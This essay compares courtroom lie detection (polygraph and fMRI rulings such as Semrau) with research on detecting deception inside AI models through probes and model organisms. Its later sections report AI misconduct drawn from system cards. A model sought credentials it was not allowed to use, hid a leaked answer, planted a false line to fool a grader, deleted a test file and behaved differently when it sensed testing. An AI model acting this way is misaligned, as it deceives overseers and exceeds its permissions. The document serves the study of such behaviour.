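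The Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one because scientists disagreed so deeply about the polygraph's reliability. Four of the justices also argued that deciding who is telling the truth is the jury's job, and that even a very reliable polygraph would intrude on it. The other four in the majority rejected this argument, as did the dissenter, so it did not become law.

Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, described in the 2009 collection by Bizzi and colleagues when American courts admitted polygraph evidence. New Mexico was the only state whose courts presumed it to be admissible. Some other courts allowed it to attack a witness's credibility, or if both sides had agreed before the test to accept the result. Greely found the exception for agreements puzzling and asked whether judges would also admit palm reading if both sides agreed to it. At least one federal court had ruled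 that a defendant facing the death penalty could use polygraph evidence to argue for a lighter sentence.

Canada's Supreme Court excluded polygraph evidence in 1987 for a different reason. An old common-law rule against "oath helping" forbids a party from calling evidence merely to show that its own witness is truthful, however accurate the technology becomes.

Polygraph tests are still used in criminal cases even when the results are kept out of trials. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York and another contributor to the collection, describes a case from his court. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a security guard at a hotel beside the World Trade Center reported finding a pilot's radio in the room safe of a guest, Abdullah Higazy. Higazy, who had served in the Egyptian Air Force, denied owning the radio and asked for a polygraph test to prove it, even though Rakoff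 told him that no court would admit the result.

An FBI agent tested Higazy without his lawyer in the room and told him repeatedly, over three hours, that he was not being truthful. Higazy became hysterical and said the radio might be his. Prosecutors charged him with lying to the FBI. Three days later, an airline pilot asked the hotel for his radio back, and the guard's story about the safe turned out to be invented.

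Rakoff ordered the government to investigate. According to the resulting report, the test had followed standard FBI practice. If the pilot had not come back for his radio, researchers studying polygraph accuracy might have counted Higazy's statement as a confirmed success for the test.

### Three scans of Lorne Semrau

The fullest American ruling on brain-scan lie detection concerns Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose two companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding Medicare and other health programmes by billing patient visits under a better-paid code than the one his psychiatrists had circled (upcoding). They said he also billed separately for a test of involuntary movements that should have been part of an ordinary visit. Semrau replied that the codes were confusing and that he had acted in good faith.

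The case therefore depended on what Semrau had intended, which is hard to prove from documents. In late 2009 his lawyer contacted Laken, the head of Cephos, who agreed to scan Semrau and testify for free.

Laken and the lawyer wrote the questions about the charges, including "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" Semrau followed on-screen instructions to lie or tell the truth. According to Stanford Law School, Cephos then compared the activity in three brain regions under the two instructions. The regions should be less active during Semrau's denials if he was innocent and telling the truth, and more active if he was guilty and lying.

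This reasoning assumes that the brain responds to the truth of an answer and not to the instruction to give it. A guilty man who had denied fraud for years might find it harder to say "yes" on command than to repeat his usual "no", and the scan would then make his denial look truthful.

Stranch (2012), in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, describes the three scans:

| Date | Subject of the questions | Result |
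|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2009 | Upcoding | Not deceptive |
| 30 December 2009, after a short break | Separate billing for the movement test | Deceptive |
| 12 January 2010 | Separate billing for the movement test | Not deceptive |

Laken blamed the "deceptive" result on fatigue. Semrau had met him at six in the morning and said after the second scan that he was very tired and had trouble reading the questions. For the third scan, Laken shortened the questions and moved the session to the evening. These changes were sensible, but he made them only after an unfavourable result. He did not repeat the favourable scan from the same morning, although he admitted that fatigue could have affected it too.

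Each scan gave a single result for all the answers. Laken conceded that it was "certainly possible" that Semrau had lied when answering some of the most important questions, and he could not estimate how many lies a person could tell and still pass. He also agreed that a scan shows only what someone believes on the day of the test. By then, Semrau might have sincerely believed he had acted in good faith, whatever he had intended when he sent the bills.

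The jury never heard about the scans. It convicted him on three counts of upcoding, although one scan had indicated that he was truthful about upcoding. It acquitted him of every charge about the movement test, although another scan had indicated that he was deceptive about it. The verdict does not establish whether the scans were right, and most of the upcoding charges also failed. The appeal court noted that he could be generally honest and still guilty on a few counts. For the same reason, a finding of general honesty would have been of little use to the jury.

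### A positive result that was "only accurate 6 percent of the time"

Laken gave another reason for disregarding the "deceptive" result. He wrote in his report that a positive result in someone who claims to be truthful is "only accurate 6 percent of the time", which would mean that such a person is almost certainly honest even when the scan indicates deception.

The figure came from a 2009 study. Laken testified that the scan in that study had recognised only 6% of truth-tellers. This percentage is the test's specificity, but Laken treated it as the chance that a person who fails is lying, which also depends on how common lying is among the people tested.

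Suppose 100 liars and 100 truth-tellers take the test, and it flags every liar. With a specificity of 6%, it also flags 94 of the truth-tellers. Of the 194 people flagged, 100 are liars, so a flagged person has a 52% chance of being a liar. That chance would be 6% only if truth-tellers outnumbered liars by about 17 to one. Peter Imrey, the statistician who had proposed the large validation trial, testified for the prosecution and called Laken's claim "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect."

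With such a low specificity, a failed test is almost worthless as evidence, because it multiplies the odds of lying by only 1 / 0.94, or about 1.06. Laken was entitled to ignore the failed result, but he could not treat it as a sign of honesty.

His figures also undermine the favourable results. His report described the third scan's finding as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person." A pass could be that conclusive only if liars never passed. By his figures, truth-tellers pass only 6% of the time, so if 6% of liars also passed, a pass would be no evidence of honesty. Semrau's results would also be unlikely even if he were honest, because someone with a 6% chance of passing each scan would pass at least two out of three only about 1% of the time.

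### The ruling, factor by factor

In May 2010, magistrate judge Tu Pham heard two days of argument and recommended excluding the fMRI lie detection scans. The trial judge accepted the recommendation, and a three-judge appeal court unanimously agreed in 2012. Judge Stranch, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, called it the first ruling in the United States on fMRI lie detection in a criminal case.

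The courts found in Semrau's favour on testing and peer review, because researchers could test the theory and had done so in the laboratory, and journals had published the results. *More on Semrau* (2012), a forensic science blog post by for-sci-law, objects that this standard is far too low. It argues that the claim that the moon will turn into green cheese in 2075 is also testable, and that publication supports a method only if the published results support it.

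Pham held it against Semrau's brain scans that nobody knew how often such scans were wrong about real accusations. The appeal court doubted whether anyone could find out, because only Semrau knew whether his denials were true. The same lack of ground truth weakens field studies of the polygraph.

The courts also held that no standards governed this kind of test and that Laken had departed from his own methods. His studies had used people aged 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63. Laken said he had assumed age would make no difference, but admitted that the effect on a man of Semrau's age was unknown. None of the studies had included a retest after conflicting results. Pham wondered whether a fourth scan would have indicated deception again. Stranch compared the procedure to "best two out of three" and warned that Laken's reasoning could justify testing anyone until they passed.

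On general acceptance, Pham quoted a 2005 paper in which Laken and his colleagues reported that experts did not consider fMRI ready for detecting lies outside the laboratory.

The appeal court also upheld the exclusion under Rule 403. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so it could not suggest questions or watch. Semrau had risked nothing, because Laken admitted that he would never have released unfavourable results. A single result for all of Semrau's answers would also not help jurors decide about dozens of separate bills.

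The forensic blog for-sci-law argues that the court confused strict standards with realism. A laboratory test can follow strict standards even if it is unrealistic, and laboratory experiments can sometimes validate a method for real cases. For example, a fingerprint is the same whether someone leaves it at a crime scene or in an experiment. But brain activity may well change when prison is at stake, so for-sci-law calls the court's conclusion "difficult to dispute".

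Greely, in *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau*, also called the ruling correct given what was then known. He and his colleagues at Stanford had given the prosecutor information before the hearing, so he was not a neutral observer. In a footnote, the court quoted Laken's remark that he would choose the scanner over a jury "any day." The court left open whether such evidence could be admitted if the technology improved.

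### Brain evidence in other courts

Two state courts that used the Frye standard reached the same result. In *Wilson v. Corestaff* (2010), a woman in New York accused an employment agency of denying her work because she had complained of sexual harassment. She wanted Laken to testify that a scan showed that her main witness was telling the truth. The judge excluded the evidence because credibility was for the jury to decide, and added that scientists did not generally accept the method.

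In 2012, Gary Smith was awaiting trial in Maryland on a charge of murdering his roommate. He said his roommate had killed himself, and he offered a brain scan to support his account. According to Wagner and colleagues, the experiment in which a simple countermeasure cut accuracy from 100% to 33% featured prominently in the case. Judge Eric Johnson excluded the scan, finding it "clear" that the method was not generally accepted. The scan's vulnerability to countermeasures would also have counted against it under the Daubert standard.

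Brain fingerprinting has a more ambiguous record in court. Farwell tested Terry Harrington more than 20 years after the murder he had been convicted of, and Harrington used the result to try to overturn his conviction. A lower court heard Farwell's evidence but refused to order a new trial. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2003 because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect, and said it did not need to consider the brainwave evidence. Kraft and Giordano (2017), in *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, report that judges typically discount brain fingerprinting because it lacks general acceptance.

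India went further than the United States in using brainwave tests, and then restricted them for a different reason. In 2008 a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of poisoning her former fiancé, relying partly on a brainwave test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling. Two years later, in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, the Supreme Court of India ruled that police could not force anyone to take a brainwave test, a polygraph test or a "truth serum". The court held that forced tests violate the right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty, because they make people reveal what they know without choosing to.

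The Indian ruling still allows voluntary tests, with safeguards such as access to a lawyer and consent before a magistrate. The results of a voluntary test are not admissible, but a court may admit evidence that the test helps police find, such as a hidden weapon. In 2025, in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar*, the Supreme Court of India applied *Selvi* again and overturned an order accepting a police plan to give truth serum to all the accused in a case.

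American courts have not settled whether the government can force a suspect into a scanner. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), which Kraft and Giordano discuss, the Supreme Court allowed police to take a blood sample without consent because blood is not testimony. But the Court added that using a person's bodily responses to determine guilt would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment", which protects against self-incrimination. This problem did not arise for Semrau and Smith, because they wanted the scans.

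### A proposed rule on evidence from AI

Rule 702 applies to experts, so it may not cover software that an ordinary witness uses. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An officer could also testify that a program had classified a suspect's statement as a lie, without knowing how the program worked.

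A federal committee tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied the conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Many commenters thought the term was too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already using such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

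In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. Furman, who chairs the committee, reports that it instead prepared a new draft limited to artificial intelligence. This draft would normally require an expert to explain how an AI system produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

The draft's commentary includes questions that Laken could not have answered well: whether the training data represent people like those in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, unless an expert can show from validation studies that errors are rare. Another concern in the commentary is that a lawyer cannot cross-examine software.

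Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has poor prospects. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

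### Schauer's case for flawed evidence

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thinks that courts have compared lie detectors with the wrong thing. In *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010), he points out that excluding a test does not stop the jury from deciding who is lying. Jurors must still decide, and they will use their own impressions of the witness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

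1. If jurors do not hear the test result, they rely on their own judgement of credibility.
2. That judgement is barely better than guessing.
3. The test, though flawed, is more accurate.
4. Jurors would give the result about as much weight as it deserves.
5. The purpose of the rules of evidence is to make verdicts more accurate.
6. Courts should therefore not exclude the test merely because it falls short of scientific standards.

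Schauer adds that the required accuracy depends on who offers the evidence. A test that is right 70% of the time should never be enough to convict, but it might properly contribute to a reasonable doubt. Scientists can measure how often a test is wrong, but whether it is good enough for a trial is a legal question, because the answer depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Schauer does not claim that brain scans are already good enough.

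Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who contributed to the collection by Bizzi and colleagues, comes close to this position when he suggests that courts might let defendants use a test that they would forbid to prosecutors. Yet he opposes admitting brain scans for now, partly because of the base rate, which is the share of defendants who lie. A court would have to assume this rate to calculate the chance that a defendant who failed a test was lying, but the law requires courts to presume that each defendant is innocent.

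An expert could avoid this difficulty by telling the jury only how much a result should change the odds, and letting jurors set the starting odds from the other evidence. But that would require known error rates, which Laken did not have.

### The replies to Schauer

Rakoff defends cross-examination by disputing the premise that jurors' judgement is barely better than guessing. The 54% figure comes from people who could not ask questions or see other evidence, whereas jurors hear lawyers test a witness's story against documents and other witnesses. Rakoff recalls how Abraham Lincoln, defending a man accused of murder, asked an eyewitness how he had seen the killing at night. The man said he had seen it by the light of a full moon, and Lincoln produced an almanac showing that the moon had been only a sliver.

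Rakoff admits that he knows of no scientific study of how well cross-examination exposes lies. Research on interviewing gives him some support, since the most successful methods also compare a statement with facts. A defender of Schauer could answer that a trial can include both cross-examination and a lie detection test. Rakoff fears that in practice the test would replace cross-examination, because people want a "magic bullet" that saves them the work.

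He also doubts that a test could detect the lies that matter to a case. His rough estimate is that 90% of important witnesses knowingly lie about something, though often not about anything that affects the case. The most common lies in his courtroom are omissions, in which each statement is true but the witness leaves out a crucial fact. A scan like Semrau's, which gives one verdict on a whole set of answers, would be little help in telling relevant lies from irrelevant ones or in detecting omissions.

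In reply, Greely questioned the premise that the test is more accurate than jurors. In 2009 he judged fMRI lie detection "interesting but not proven", and wrote that ineffective lie detection only does harm. He proposed requiring companies to prove a method safe and effective before selling it, as drug makers must. He did not object to the technology in principle, and thought it plausible that some pattern of brain activity would eventually reveal when some people are lying.

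The evidence favours Greely on this point. In the mock sabotage study, which came closest to a real accusation, failing the scan multiplied the odds of guilt by about 1.5, while an unaided observer's judgement that someone is lying multiplies them by about 1.2. Neither figure comes from real trials, and the difference is too small and uncertain to support a claim that the scan is better. Schauer's argument is stronger for the polygraph, which did much better than unaided observers in studies of specific incidents, and for tests of concealed knowledge when the details have stayed secret.

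One-sided testing weakens the same premise, even for a good test. If a test is right 80% of the time for both liars and truth-tellers, and a defendant takes it once, a pass multiplies the odds that he is lying by 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If he can instead take up to three tests in secret and show the jury any pass, a liar has a 49% chance of passing at least once and a truth-teller has a 99% chance, assuming the test's errors are independent. A pass then multiplies the odds that he is lying by about 0.49, so it is weaker evidence that he is telling the truth.

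Courts could fix this by requiring both sides to agree in advance on the questions, the examiner and the number of tests. That is the best justification for the agreements that puzzle Greely, although they cannot make a bad test accurate.

Some worry that brain images would lead jurors to give a lie detection result too much weight. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel found that people rated the reasoning in short science articles more highly when a brain image accompanied the text. But in 2011 Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues found that brain images did not sway mock jurors any more than the expert's testimony about the brain did on its own. In 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues reported ten further experiments, with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the image had little or no effect.

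In the most relevant experiment, in 2011, McCabe, Castel and Matthew Rhodes gave mock jurors a summary of a murder trial. More of them voted to convict when the evidence that the defendant was lying came from fMRI than when it came from a polygraph or a heat-sensing camera, or when there was no such evidence. When a lawyer questioned the scan's validity in cross-examination, the conviction rate fell to about what it was without lie detection evidence. People reading a summary may not behave like a real jury, but the result suggests that a competent opposing lawyer can overcome the scan's influence, though defendants whose lawyers do not understand the science may still be at risk.

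Four justices in *Scheffer* accepted an argument based on the jury's role, which holds that accuracy is not the only purpose of the rules of evidence. They contrasted a DNA expert, who tells jurors something they could not know, with a polygraph expert, who only offers another opinion about whether to believe a witness. But if the polygraph expert's opinion were much better founded than the jurors' own, that expert would also be telling them something they could not know, and they would remain free to reject it.

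A stronger version of the objection concerns legitimacy. A defendant may be more willing to accept the judgement of twelve citizens who listened to him than a score from a machine, even if the machine is right more often. Greater accuracy would not remove that objection. No court has yet had to rely on it alone, because none of the lie detectors that courts have considered was accurate enough to make the decision difficult.

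## The case for reading deception from inside AI models

Nobody could tell how often Laken's scans were wrong about real accusations, but researchers have much more control over AI models. They can train a model to keep a secret, ask about the secret hundreds of times and record every number the model computes while it answers. If deception is easier to detect from the inside than from behaviour, this should be easiest to show in AI models.

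### Why behaviour may not be enough

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause false beliefs in order to achieve something. A model might behave helpfully while its developers test it and pursue a different goal after release, or deliberately fail a test of a dangerous ability. A model capable enough to recognise the tests could answer them as an honest model would, and asking more questions might not reveal the deception.

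Smith and colleagues think some kinds of deception can be handled without an internal detector. A chatbot that flatters people can mislead them, for example, but developers can measure flattery in its answers and train against it. A strategically deceptive model, however, might try to defeat this kind of measurement.

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, which at present often reveals a plan to deceive. But the text does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and future models may be able to plan a deception without writing it down. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, add that developers have repeatedly rewarded or penalised the reasoning text by accident during training, which could teach a model to leave out anything incriminating.

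*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will help auditors as one of several tools, even if it reacts to misbehaviour in general, not just lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. A single dangerous action might be a mistake, but evidence that the model also had a dangerous goal would suggest it will try again.

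### How a linear probe works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

One of the best-known probes for deception comes from a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*. Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt it, describe the procedure:

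1. Take simple factual statements and put them after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive. Cut off the last five words of each statement, which often determine whether it is true.
2. Run the text through the model and record the activations of the last five remaining tokens at one layer.
3. Find the weights that best separate the honest examples from the deceptive ones.
4. To judge a new reply, score each of its tokens and take the average.
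5. Score a large set of replies to harmless requests, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the usual formula for one token:

**P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)**

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1 without changing which token scores higher, so the example below leaves it out.

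Suppose a layer has only two activations per token. They average (1, 4) in the honest examples and (3, 3) in the deceptive ones. A simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the honest average from the deceptive one, which gives (2, −1). With b set to zero, a reply of three tokens might score as follows:

| Token | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 3) | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 |
| Second | (4, 2) | 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 |
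| Third | (3, 4) | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 |

The average is 3. If only ten of 1,000 harmless replies score above 2.5, the threshold is 2.5 and the probe flags this reply. Langleben's group used the same kind of calculation on 19 brain regions in its playing-card experiment.

### From 96% to 73%

In an early success in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the text. The probes distinguished the triggered state from the normal one with an AUC above 0.99, according to *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026). The examples used to build the probes contained no information about the trigger or the specific bad behaviour.

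Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a probe on something closer to ordinary deception. In one test, a model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a reason to lie. The probe had been built from short factual statements, a very different kind of text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probe's AUC on such new cases was 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of harmless ones.

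The second claim turned out to depend on an apparent mistake in the published code, which Cooney and colleagues had to copy to reproduce the reported performance. The method was supposed to average the token scores within each harmless reply, then find the threshold that 1% of replies exceeded. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and found the threshold that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold set as described, the share of deceptive replies caught in a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

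The fall implies the correct threshold was higher, possibly because pooling gives short replies little influence. If 980 harmless replies have 100 tokens each and 20 high-scoring ones have only five, those 20 make up 2% of the replies but only about 0.1% of the tokens. A threshold based on tokens could then be low enough to flag all 20, twice the intended number.

The correction does not affect the AUC, and the corrected figure is still good. If it held in real use, a flag would multiply the odds of deception by about 73, compared with five for the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph at its suspicious threshold. But if one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 7% of flagged replies would be deceptive. The 1% false alarm rate was also measured on harmless requests, and the probe might flag honest answers to a manager's awkward questions more often.

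In another recent test, reported in *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work had an AUC of 0.979, but the share of deceptive cases it caught depended heavily on the threshold. It caught 56.8% with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged at most 1%. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts from Google's Gemini, so it measured GLM's response to Gemini's deception and could not have detected anything that happened only inside Gemini.

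### Larger models and many directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then used probes on the last token's activations to distinguish the two kinds of argument. The models had between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Probes on the smallest did no better than guessing. They were right 70% to 80% of the time on ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters and more than 90% of the time on a reasoning model with 7 billion, though the last figure comes from only one model. The probes worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

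Boxo and colleagues also asked how many separate patterns carried the signal. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. They removed that direction from every example, trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until the probes were reduced to guessing. The subtraction is the one that Lee and colleagues used to remove selfishness from their predictor, with k set to 1, but applied to the activations instead of the weights:

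**h′ = h − (h · w / w · w) × w**

In the example above, the second token's activations change from (4, 2) to (1.6, 3.2). The old probe now scores them 2 × 1.6 − 3.2 = 0, so any later success must come from a different direction. Boxo and colleagues found about 20 useful directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two of the larger models.

This is encouraging if it means a model would have to suppress many signals to hide a lie. But an argument for a wrong answer can differ from an argument for a right one in many ways besides deception, and each difference could add its own directions. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that a model told to argue for a wrong answer may not be deceiving anyone.

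Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend with scale in a much larger study. They tested 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, on trivia questions under many different instructions to be honest or to lie. The rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 and generally did better on more capable models. If this trend continues, probes could become more useful as models become more dangerous.

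But a second AI model that read the whole transcript, including the chain of thought but not the instruction to lie, often did even better than the probe. On GLM-5.1, for example, the second model's balanced accuracy was 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the probe. This was an easy test for the second model because nobody had told the models being tested to keep their lies out of their reasoning.

### The same denial, true and false

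A probe should have the greatest advantage when the same sentence is a lie from one model and true from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this with two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a bad behaviour. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell the false denials from the true ones. The probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

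This probe is a small neural network, more elaborate than a linear probe, that reads six layers and many tokens at once. The researchers trained it on about 153,000 examples. In most of these, the false statement contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. To test a denial, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's score when the reply is "Yes" with its score when the reply is "No". Like a polygraph examiner's comparison questions, this is meant to cancel out whatever else about the conversation affects the score.

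They also tested lies about facts. They kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. In the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probe distinguished almost perfectly between answers that matched the model's original answer and those that did not. It also detected false statements that models developed in China made about politically sensitive topics, with an AUC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

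The results for hidden goals were more mixed. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight model organisms, just over 0.8 for two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths. Seven of the eight came from the AI Security Institute, whose own detectors had done much worse on such models.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. Before a model produces a word, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability that the model would admit to an untruthful answer with the probability that it would deny it. The median AUC across the eight model organisms was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the probe. Even if a model denies its goal every time, the probability of an admission can still reveal the deception. Examiners cannot measure such probabilities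 in a human suspect. In a model, the method requires only the output probabilities, not the hidden activations.

The eighth model organism had a hidden goal only when it was talking to business customers, whom it tried to steer towards renting computers from a fictional company. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to these customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to users of the free version. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free version the model may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free version would have missed the hidden goal.

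Reading activations had a clearer advantage when models secretly worked on a forbidden side task. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than an AI monitor that read the model's actions but not its reasoning.

### Why models are easier subjects than people

A brain scan measures activity coarsely and indirectly. A model's activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers with access to the model can save all of them exactly, without having to correct for head movement or discard recordings spoiled by blinking.

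Researchers can also repeat a test on a model, which, unlike Semrau, does not tire or remember its first answer. In the tests with hints, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran each question up to 16 times to get both an honest and a deceptive answer to the same prompt. Lie detection in people has no comparison this close, because nobody can return a person to exactly the same state and ask again.

Researchers can instead change one detail and see whether the apparent deception changes with it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines to go out as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. With a model, researchers can vary what the prompt says about the other party and measure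 how the model's answers change.

Exact copies of an AI model also compute in the same way, so a probe trained on one copy fits all of them, whereas differences between people's brains cause problems for fMRI classifiers. But further training can change the model, and Cooney and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of their model organisms.

Researchers can also test whether an internal signal causes behaviour by adding a pattern to a model's activations or subtracting it. This is far more precise than stimulating a person's frontal lobe through the skull. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a case in which the model searched a computer for passwords and similar credentials that it did not have permission to use. An internal pattern associated with unsafe code was active at the time. Moderately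 strengthening the pattern made the model more likely to refuse the task. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model no longer considered that approach. Researchers could not have learned from a recording alone that the same pattern could both lead the model to consider an action and deter it from acting.

The last advantage is that researchers can train a model to lie, whereas field studies of the polygraph often rely on confessions to establish who lied. Researchers know what they trained such a "model organism" to do and can generate thousands of examples from it, although it is harder to prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says.

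These advantages give strong reasons to expect researchers to learn more about deception in models than in people. They improve the measurements and experiments, but even a perfectly recorded signal can come from something that only accompanies deception.

### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

Developers have begun to use internal evidence to examine their own models. Anthropic experimented with it when assessing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two months later, the company described its first large-scale use of such evidence during training, on Claude Mythos Preview.

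Anthropic used a second network to break the model's activations down into recurring patterns, or features, including some related to deception and manipulation. It flagged training transcripts in which one of these features was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set. Another AI system then sorted the transcripts into groups and removed those in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it. This filtering was necessary because the features respond to the idea of deception as well as to the act. Staff examined the most worrying groups themselves.

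A second tool, the activation verbaliser, is a version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe activations in words. It can invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to an idea that appears across many tokens.

In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to look at database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that the model saw the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating became active. The model then submitted the leaked answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious. The cover-up was already evident from the model's written reasoning, so the internal evidence was most useful for showing when the accident turned into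 cheating.

Internal evidence added more in another case. The model had been told not to use macros, small programs that automate a task, but it used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. A reader could tell from the script that the line was false, but nothing the model wrote explained why it was there. The verbaliser's descriptions included "compliance marker" and "possibly to cheat detection", which suggests that the line was meant to fool an automatic grader.

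The two tools did not always agree. When the model deleted a test file to get round a problem, the verbaliser described a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, but Anthropic found no feature for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that its own set of features was incomplete. But the task's instructions had mentioned rewards, so the descriptions could partly reflect what the model had just read. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader influenced the model's actions in either of these two cases.

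Internal evidence may be most valuable for checking whether behavioural tests can be trusted. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview recognised a test in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model did not say so. In about 2,700 turns of real use inside the company, it found such signs in only seven. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, an early version of the model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests, but there was little effect on deception. The behavioural tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and nobody could have measured the difference from its answers alone.

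Later models appear to recognise tests more often. Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results in those audits.

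## Whether AI lie detectors have the same weaknesses

Polygraphs and brain scans have three weaknesses: researchers often cannot be sure who lied, accuracy falls when the people or the lies change, and the signals also accompany honest behaviour. Lie detectors for AI models share all three. The uncertainty about who lied is the most surprising, since researchers can train a model to lie and keep a record of what they taught it.

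### Deciding whether a model has lied

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such a record is not enough to label a reply as strategic deception, because researchers need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. If they guess wrong about either, they will build and test their detector on mislabelled examples.

An AI lie detector may flag a reflex as strategic deception. A stick insect fools birds without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewards it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalises any summary that mentions nationality. The model learns to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which gets past the monitor. It may be hiding its reasons, but Smith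 and colleagues think it more likely that it just picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. The same doubt applies to the "sleeper agents" on which probes did so well in 2024, because a model that misbehaves when it sees a trigger may not be trying to fool anyone.

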